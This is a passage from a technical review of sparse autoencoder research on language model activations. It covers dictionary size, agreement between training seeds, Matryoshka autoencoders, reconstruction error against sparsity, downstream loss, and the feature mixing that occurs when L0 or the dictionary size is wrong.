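The decomposition shows that related directions overlap, but not why they do, so the language model does not necessarily build its representation of Einstein from these parts. A meta-autoencoder will find any direction that the latents for many scientists share. We would expect such a direction under both readings of splitting, whether the latents are composites or, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, true features that the model places close together.

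The unexplained 45% of the variance also matters. A famous German scientist could be Max Planck, so the Einstein direction presumably contains something that distinguishes Einstein from Planck. Some of the variance may be unexplained only because the meta-autoencoder is imperfect or because four active meta-latents are too few. But a dictionary that kept only the meta-latents would probably be less complete, even if its units were harder to divide.

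Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepted that a separate latent for Einstein may be justified, but tried to make latents less decomposable in general. He trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 large together with a meta-autoencoder, and penalised latents whose directions the meta-autoencoder could easily reconstruct. At the best setting, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5% and scores for how well short explanations matched the latents rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%.

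Levinson's examples are less encouraging than the averages. An ordinary latent for the word "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and its explanation scored 0.73. The new method gave each sense its own latent, but their explanations scored 0.68 and 0.17. With a stronger penalty, the latents' firing became more correlated than it was with no penalty, and the error rose by 13 to 20%. He thinks this penalty pushed directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. If so, making latents as hard to decompose as possible is the wrong goal.

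### Uniqueness and random seeds

Researchers can train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compare the latents. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder templates and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

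The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a quite different explanation.

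These results seem hard to reconcile with the 94% match that Leask and colleagues found. Part of the difference is the type of autoencoder. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK and found more agreement when they used an L1 penalty. In their experiments, agreement also fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that TopK autoencoders can be quite consistent. They also used Pythia-160M, and found an average cosine of about 0.80 between paired latents from two runs. That average is not the share of latents the runs have in common, but 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which suggests much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. However, Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, trained them on a different part of the network, and chose the training settings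 that gave the most agreement.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries have the same N, and every set of 2k directions within each is linearly independent. If both exactly reproduce a rich enough set of vectors with at most k active latents per vector, the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their latents.

Real autoencoders don't meet these conditions, since they always leave some error. The theorem also uses k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents out of N vectors, which is about 10²⁹⁴ vectors for N = 16,384 and k = 50, though fewer may be enough in practice. And since the theorem takes N as given, it doesn't determine which N to use.

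Song and colleagues' artificial data is more useful for that question:

| True features | N | Match with the true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In a smaller test with 16 features, TopK scored about 0.97 on both measures when N equalled the true number of features. With too many latents, different runs can learn different but equally good matches for the same feature. With too few, each run has to leave out or blend features, and runs may differ in how they do this.

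If a language model had a definite number of features, we might therefore expect agreement between runs to peak when N is close to that number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide data for a rough check. They trained many TopK autoencoders with different seeds and counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it. These are the shares of stable latents in some of their dictionaries:

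| Language model and layer | N = 16,384 | N = 32,768 | N = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

So far, agreement between runs does not identify a right dictionary size. Stability rises with N in some layers and falls in others, and it peaks at the middle size only in layers 7 and 10 of Pythia-160M. Different layers may have different numbers of features, and three sizes are too few to rule out peaks elsewhere. Larger dictionaries also contain more candidates for a match.

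Longer training doesn't seem to make separate runs learn the same latents either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained one type of GPT-2 dictionary on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs levelled off at about 8%. Training with an L1 penalty nearly eliminated such latents, but the resulting dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0.

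The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They fired less often and mostly responded to surface patterns, such as words containing "Tor". Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower firing frequency.

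Unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same part of activation space, much as two people can use different axes to describe positions on the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. The autoencoders found the plane, but latents for these 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, while latents for the other 80 almost always reappeared.

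Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this can't explain every unstable latent. But it means that two dictionaries can differ in their individual latents and still contain much the same information. Uniqueness seems to hold only for a large core of mostly common latents.

### The case for an idealised set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. This is consistent with some of the evidence above, since it predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete. They point out that it would also make the choice of N less important, because a small dictionary would still be a usable summary of the idealised set.

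Their best evidence that the features are real comes from two one-layer language models with different random seeds. They trained an autoencoder on each model and matched each latent in the first autoencoder to the latent in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, although many of the remaining latents still received explanations with high scores. So the stable latents seem to depend on something the language model has learned.

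Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and their largest dictionary was about 340 times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. They decomposed the latents of only one dictionary in detail, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. A much larger dictionary might come closer to such units, but it could also learn more combinations. Dorrell's result on the L1 penalty suggests that a large enough dictionary would start to list individual data points.

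It seems more useful to think of a small dictionary as a summary, but a summary can leave things out. The 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary, for example, has no broader latent that covers "make sure", and it reconstructs those tokens badly. In a medium-sized dictionary, absorption can leave gaps even in the general latents.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the closest match to that latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

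### Training several sizes at once

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are meant to keep the general latents intact while adding specific ones. The main version of Bussmann and colleagues has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can by themselves. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors:

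loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

(Training also uses a small extra term to revive dead latents.)

The earlier example of the token "short", with x = w₁ + w₂ and w₁ standing for "starts with S", shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. If the general latent fires, the smallest dictionary misses only w₂, for a squared error of 1. If the specific latent absorbs the general one, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither part, and the squared error is 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss for every nested dictionary that contains the general latent but not the specific one.

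Nested dictionaries don't fully prevent absorption, because two latents that first appear in the same one can still absorb each other without added penalty. This may be why absorption fell slightly further when Bussmann and colleagues used ten nested dictionaries, although reconstruction and interpretability worsened.

The table compares Matryoshka with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. The first three rows are for an L0 of 40 and 65,536 latents. The last is from a separate test with 36,864 latents.

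| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Variance of latent directions explained by a meta-autoencoder | 55% | 42% |

Absorption fell by a very large amount, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. At higher L0, downstream loss was about the same for both methods. Training took about 50% longer.

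The last row also helps explain why latents are decomposable. Both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same model, but the Matryoshka directions overlap less with one another. At least some of the overlap in ordinary dictionaries therefore comes from how they are trained rather than from the language model. The 42% that remains could come from either.

When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders performed the same or better on almost every test, while other types often got worse. The tests included detecting a property of a text with a single latent and removing one concept without affecting others. But Matryoshka autoencoders had no clear advantage on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the features in advance.

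The method makes the choice of N matter less, but it doesn't find canonical units. Someone still has to choose the five sizes, and that choice affects which latents count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method also doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever works best for the task. Reconstruction error can't be the basis for this choice, because it is nearly always lowest for the largest dictionary.

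One test limited a simple classifier to a single latent from a GPT-2 dictionary. It covered eight datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether an Amazon review was positive or which language a text was in. The best dictionary size varied between datasets, and accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as size increased. Another test removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts were affected. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not with every increase in size.

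This makes sense if some concepts are more general than others. A small dictionary may have one latent for French text, while a larger one may split it among many. The small dictionary probably has no latent for a rare disease, and the earlier results from Claude suggest that the dictionary size must be at least about one over a concept's frequency to include it. A Matryoshka autoencoder is a reasonable choice for someone who needs both general and specific concepts, or does not yet know which concepts will matter.

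Researchers can also use several sizes in sequence. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a small dictionary to find broad categories of behaviour, then using a larger one to look more closely at one of those categories, as they did with base64.

If other people need to find the same latents, agreement between runs may matter more than dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method requires training several autoencoders to get one, and it is most likely to leave out the rarer latents.

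## The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error

At a fixed dictionary size, fewer active latents per token mean a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually show this by training several autoencoders with the same N and different sparsity settings, then plotting error against L0. This curve is called the sparsity–fidelity frontier. A larger dictionary normally has less error at the same L0.

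Adding latents sometimes raises a trained autoencoder's reconstruction error, although an ideal autoencoder could avoid this by leaving the extra latents unused. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found that, for the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of 50, dictionaries with about 128,000 latents had a higher error than those with 16,000.

### A curve without a knee

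Cunningham and colleagues traced the frontier for small Pythia models by varying the weight of the L1 penalty. The curves were smooth, with no "bump" or "knee". The researchers took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations into a sparse code, but said confirming it would take many more experiments.

Suppose that every activation vector is the sum of exactly 20 perpendicular features of equal strength, and the dictionary has a latent for each feature. Each of these 20 latents left out adds 5% of the vector's squared length to the error. The error then falls in a straight line until L0 reaches 20 and stays at zero after that, so the knee in the curve marks the true number of features in each vector.

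A correct decomposition doesn't have to produce a sharp corner in the curve of reconstruction error against the number of active latents. If each token has 50 features, and each contributes 10% less to the activation's squared length than the one before, then keeping the strongest 10 leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained, keeping 20 leaves 12%, and keeping 30 leaves 4%. The curve is smooth even though the features are well defined. Variation in the number of features per token would also blur a corner. The absence of a corner is therefore only weak evidence against a correct decomposition.

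### An exchange rate between N and k

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 with many combinations of N and k, and fitted a formula to the fraction of variance left unexplained:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k.

| N | k | First term | Second term | Error |
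|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 32 | 0.246 | 0.199 | 0.445 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |

For a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 32 active per token, quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary 16 times larger. The exact equivalent is a dictionary of about 830,000 latents. In this range, doubling the number of active latents therefore has about the same effect as quadrupling the dictionary size. The 16-times-larger dictionary needs 16 times as many weights, but a reader still has only 32 latents to examine per token.

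Each doubling of the dictionary size N removes 11% of the fit's first term at k = 32 active latents per token and 14% at k = 128, so a larger dictionary helps more when more latents are active. According to the fit, the error at k = 32 cannot fall below 0.199, however large the dictionary is.

The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. It also describes a single layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family at k = 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as N grew.

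The benefit of a larger dictionary also varies between layers of the same model. Zaher and colleagues fitted a simpler formula, without the second term, to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Five-sixths of the way through each model, the error fell with N at nearly the same rate as for GPT-4, but it fell more slowly in the middle and final layers. For three layers of the 2B model they examined more closely, the fitted rates imply that a dictionary four times as large reduces the error by 15% to 27%, depending on the layer.

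The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues may explain why the error falls as a power of the number of latents, N. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and N latents cover the N most common features, the features left out have a total frequency proportional to N^−α, and the error falls at the same rate. If latents mostly tile curved features instead, the error falls as N^−β. The measured exponent should be the smaller of the two, so we can't use it to tell whether the added latents represent new features.

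### One active latent and an unlimited dictionary

Gao and colleagues note that an unlimited dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be uninteresting. It would have a latent pointing in every direction, so every x would have a matching latent. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table of possible vectors that doesn't show what any two of them have in common.

A single latent's direction must be within about 6 degrees of an activation vector to leave at most 1% of the vector's squared length unexplained. A dictionary would need more than 10^767 latents to cover all directions in 768 dimensions this closely. Real activations don't point in every direction, so they would need fewer, but no actual dictionary is anywhere near this size.

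The example still shows that a lower frontier does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. Even at ordinary sizes, an autoencoder can lower its error by using latents for combinations, so a dictionary with the wrong latents can have a lower frontier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a good frontier necessary but not sufficient. Comparing errors across dictionary sizes has a related problem. As Gao and colleagues point out, naming k latents from a longer list conveys more information, which makes reconstruction easier with a larger dictionary.

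### What else changes with N and k

Because of these problems, Gao and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 small dictionaries in three other ways.

The first test was whether the dictionary had latents for properties that the researchers expected the model to represent, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each latent separately and recorded the lowest loss.

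The second was whether a short pattern of tokens could explain when a latent fires. The method takes a text that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, and checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced by any other token. This guards against explanations that are too broad. For example, if a latent fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" is too broad because it also covers many cases where the latent doesn't fire.

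The third measure was how many of the model's predictions change when a latent is set to zero. The researchers recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, at the current position and later ones, and computed the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of these changes. If m scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, this equals m. The idea is that a natural unit should affect only a few predictions.

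| Test on GPT-2 small | Larger N | Larger k |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent for a known property | generally better | better, then worse |
| Explanation by token patterns | better | worse |
| Few predictions affected by removing a latent | generally better | better, then worse |

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Raising k improved results on the first and third tests but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. At k = 512, which is close to the model's 768 dimensions, results on the first and third tests got worse, and many latents fired on a large share of tokens. Setting one latent to zero affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for one coordinate of the residual stream.

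These tests have limits. The first relies on researchers knowing which properties a model should represent, and Gao and colleagues call it quite noisy. The second can only find simple patterns. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 on activations predicted from the token patterns alone, the best result was better than that of a model that predicts each token from the previous one, but it lost most of what the autoencoder reconstructed.

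### SAEBench across widths and sparsity levels

Karvonen and colleagues later made a broader comparison, with results less favourable to large dictionaries. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. The table shows the main trends for Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Larger N | Larger L0 |
|---|---|---|
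| Downstream loss | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | often worse |
| Absorption | worse | better |
| Removing an unwanted association | worse for most types | best at moderate L0 |
| Detecting a property with one latent | little difference | sometimes best at moderate L0 |

In the interpretability test, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The test of unwanted associations starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers set a few gender-related latents, usually 20, to zero and measure whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. This works well if a few latents contain all the information about gender and little else.

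Most types of autoencoder did worse on that test as the dictionary grew, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed. This suggests that the decline is not just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The researchers suspect feature splitting or absorption, either of which would spread a concept over more latents.

Undertraining is another possible cause, since every dictionary got the same number of training tokens and larger ones need more. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Matryoshka autoencoders had the same training budget and generally got better at removing unwanted associations as N grew.

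The frontier between sparsity and reconstruction error predicted the other results poorly. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests, although its frontier ranked fifth of seven and BatchTopK's ranked first. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU had the worst frontier, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 they were the best at detecting a property with a single latent.

No single L0 was best on every test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, but results on some tests were better at much higher values. One test involves changing a single fact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. This worked best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, so the concepts can't be changed separately.

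These results may not fully apply to other models. Matryoshka's advantage in removing unwanted associations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because this small model represents professions and gender less clearly. Methods without autoencoders also outperformed the autoencoders on several of the tasks, so a high score means only that a dictionary is good compared with other dictionaries.

### Downstream loss

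A reconstruction can look accurate and still damage the language model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 25 to 40, which means the loss rose by 0.47. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 did far less damage, but with it GPT-4 still predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

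When L0 is fixed and only N changes, downstream loss is closely related to reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two on GPT-2 small. But at the same L0 and reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders had a lower downstream loss than other types.

When He and colleagues doubled the L0 target from 80 to 160 in their Qwen3-1.7B dictionaries, downstream loss generally improved but the variance explained barely changed. These are averages over all layers, for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

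The small effect on variance explained is consistent with the GPT-4 formula, which predicts that the same change at N = 65,536 would raise it only from 61% to 65%. But the improvement in downstream loss suggests that the additional latents carry information that affects the model's predictions more than its share of the variance would indicate.

For attention outputs in Qwen3, dictionaries with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000 at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest feature splitting and absorption as causes. The learning rate could also be responsible, because they used the same one for every dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable rate falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of latents, so the limit for the larger dictionaries would be about half that for the smaller ones.

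*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, contains a more extreme case. With k = 8, an autoencoder for the middle layer of Pythia-410M explained 96% of the variance, but running the model on its reconstructions increased the loss by about 76%. For Pythia-70M, the figures were 81% and 66%. The larger model's reconstruction scored much better on variance explained, but its squared error per token was almost four times as large.

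The reason is that the variance at that layer of the larger model was about 18 times as large, and most of it lay along one direction. The log reports a measure of how many directions share the variance, and its value of 1.18 implies that the largest direction accounts for roughly 90%. A dictionary that reproduced only this direction would therefore explain about 90% of the variance while losing everything else. To a first approximation, the change in downstream loss is

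g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector. An error along a direction with little variance can be costly if the gradient there is large.

The 76% figure is weak evidence about well-trained autoencoders, because only 12% of the latents were alive after 10 million training tokens. With five times as much training, the increase for Pythia-70M fell from 66% to 33%. With ten times as much training at k = 32, the increase was 8% for Pythia-410M, slightly less than for Pythia-70M. But the problem with variance explained does not depend on undertraining, and this problem may have contributed to the Qwen3 result.

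Downstream loss also measures only part of what a reconstruction preserves. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing whether a newly trained linear readout can still predict a given property from the reconstruction x̂. The information may still be there even if the language model's fixed later layers can no longer use it in the same way.

### The error that remains as N grows

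A larger dictionary can remove error that comes from missing features. To estimate how much of the error this might be, Engels and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the error vector x − x̂ from x, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Another linear predictor explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so the error's size is easier to predict than its direction.

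Missing features would explain why a linear map can predict part of the reconstruction error from the activation x. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the feature's direction stays in the error whenever the feature is present. A linear map can predict this part of the error from x if the direction is nearly perpendicular to those of the other features. The predictable share of the error was smaller for larger dictionaries, as expected if they miss fewer features.

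Shrinkage can't explain most of the predicted error. If the reconstructions were simply too short, the error would be parallel to the original activation x. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts:

1. features that do not have a latent yet;
2. a dense part of the activation vector that no sparse code can capture;
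3. mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces, such as wrong activations.

They think the predictable error consists mostly of the first two parts, and the remainder mostly of the third. To check this, they used an autoencoder's outputs as artificial activation vectors, because they knew exactly which latents had produced each one, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the second and third parts correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on the structure of real dictionaries.

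The remainder limits what a larger dictionary can achieve. It hardly shrank as the dictionary size N grew at a fixed number of active latents (L0), but it did shrink as L0 rose. Similarly, the second term of the formula for GPT-4 depends on k but not on N. A larger dictionary and more active latents are therefore only partly interchangeable, because they reduce different errors.

Both kinds of reconstruction error increased the language model's downstream loss roughly in proportion to their size. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens, so the error does not seem to be random from one dictionary to the next.

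It is less clear that the autoencoder introduces the remainder. If the encoder caused it, a better method for choosing the activations should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step solver that used the same number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. The remainder might instead come from errors in the learned directions, or it might be part of the activation vector.

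Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation vector may be unstructured noise. They trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. According to Zaher and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, the error fell as N^−0.04 for the noise and about N^−0.26 for real activations, where N is the dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error for noise and 16% for real activations. If activations are a mixture of structure and noise, the error will fall quickly at first and then level off as the dictionary grows.

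Zaher and colleagues propose curvature as an additional cause of reconstruction error. A few latents with variable strengths can cover a flat region of activation space, but a curved surface bends away from any flat region they cover. Six Gemma 2 layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate the level at which the error stops falling. That level was higher in layers with more curved and higher-dimensional activations. Six layers are too few to separate the effects of the two properties, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as N grew, while curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest dictionary size. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

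Zaher and colleagues also argue that, for small k, curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many latents. This can't be right for the best possible dictionary, because unlimited latents could cover a curved surface point by point, as in the k = 1 case. For the same reason, the second term of the GPT-4 formula can't be a true limit. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues more carefully describe an error that shrinks only slowly over the dictionary sizes anyone can train, and leave open whether it would persist at larger sizes. Some of the levelling off may also come from training, since the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries got less training relative to their size.

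Finally, some features may stay in the error because adding them to an existing latent would not lower the training loss. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary of a given size can leave out a feature if, for each latent, the feature varies widely across the tokens where that latent is inactive. Mixing the feature into a latent would presumably make that latent fire on many more tokens, and the extra penalty would outweigh the better reconstruction. A new latent could represent the feature, so this kind of error should shrink as the dictionary grows.

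## Whether there is a correct number of active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. Most would agree that a very high L0 defeats the purpose, but they otherwise consider any point on the sparsity–fidelity frontier a reasonable compromise. The smooth curves of Cunningham and colleagues, which have no knee, fit this view.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. If activation vectors are sums of features, this value is the average number of features present per token, which they call the true L0. They find that an autoencoder with a different L0 learns directions that mix several features, even if it reconstructs activations well.

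### Toy models with a known answer

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with artificial data. Their first dataset is the one described earlier, with five features and a true L0 of 2. The features are perpendicular, and one of them has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. They started it from the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the training loss, not from a poor initialization. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no components of one another.

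When the correlation was −0.4, the four latents took on a negative component instead. Without correlation there was no mixing. Mixing increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, since most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activation vector, and they suspect that negative mixing helps explain why it often works poorly. The added direction may be a combination that never occurs in real text.

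The second dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions with random correlations. The most common feature is present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%, and the reported true L0 is 11. (Frequencies that fall evenly between these values add up to only 9.9, so one of the reported numbers must be slightly off.)

| L0 of the autoencoder | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
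| 11 | All 50 features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and others that mix features |

A low L0 early in training also causes errors that persist after the L0 is raised. When the L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training, whereas an autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features.

### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

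To find out why training moves away from the correct features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, which had the wrong directions. The trained autoencoder had the lower error at every L0 below 11, so anyone comparing the two on a frontier plot would reject the correct dictionary.

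They also prove that if some inputs have more features than a TopK autoencoder can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of its reconstruction error.

The proof uses an input with two features of strength 1, where only the first one's latent can fire. The correct dictionary misses the second feature, which gives an error of 1. Tilting the first latent slightly, so that it points along w₁ + 0.1w₂, lowers the error on this input to 0.80 but raises the error on inputs with only the first feature from 0 to 0.01. The decrease is proportional to the tilt and the increase is proportional to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. This applies to nearly every latent, because nearly all of them sometimes fire while another feature is left out.

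The proof implies positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, but the toy autoencoders showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the sign of the mixing to the correlation, but the relevant term in their proof is a product of two positive strengths, so it can't be negative. The proof and the experiments probably differ because the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token. A latent then only needs to correct for whether that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires.

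The proof also gives a different threshold from the true L0. With TopK, the problem arises if any input has more than k features, so k would have to match the largest number of features on any input, not the average. At k = 11, many inputs in the 50-feature dataset would still have more than k features. BatchTopK largely avoids this by letting the number of active latents vary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK but did not test this. Whether they hold matters for releases that use TopK, such as *Qwen-Scope*.

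When L0 is too high, more latents are active than there are features. Many different dictionaries can then reconstruct the input equally well, so the correct one no longer has a lower reconstruction error than the others. This would explain why the damage was less systematic at an L0 of 18 than at 5.

### Too few latents

Mixing of this kind is called hedging, and it also happens when the dictionary is too small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the simplest case, an autoencoder with one latent for two features. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the second was present in 5%, only together with the first.

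The latent learned mostly the first feature, but also about a quarter as much of the second. A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If the latent points along w₁ + t·w₂, its average error is

(0.20t² + 0.05(1 − t)²) / (1 + t²)

This is 0.050 for the correct direction, t = 0, and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at t = 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the second feature never appears alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

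A strong L1 penalty did prevent the mixing when the second feature could also appear alone but was still positively correlated with the first. Independent features did not mix even without this penalty, and the decoder bias included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly its frequency. This supports the explanation above for why uncorrelated features do not mix.

In both forms of hedging, a feature is present on a token but no active latent represents it. Either the dictionary has no latent for the feature, or too few latents can fire and others are selected instead of the feature's own. The latents that do fire then reduce the reconstruction error by including part of the missing feature.

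A larger dictionary increases absorption but reduces hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. Absorption changes which inputs the general latent fires on but leaves its direction correct, whereas hedging also changes the direction.

Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both the extended version and an unextended copy. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move along the new one's. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

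In one case they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly in such links.

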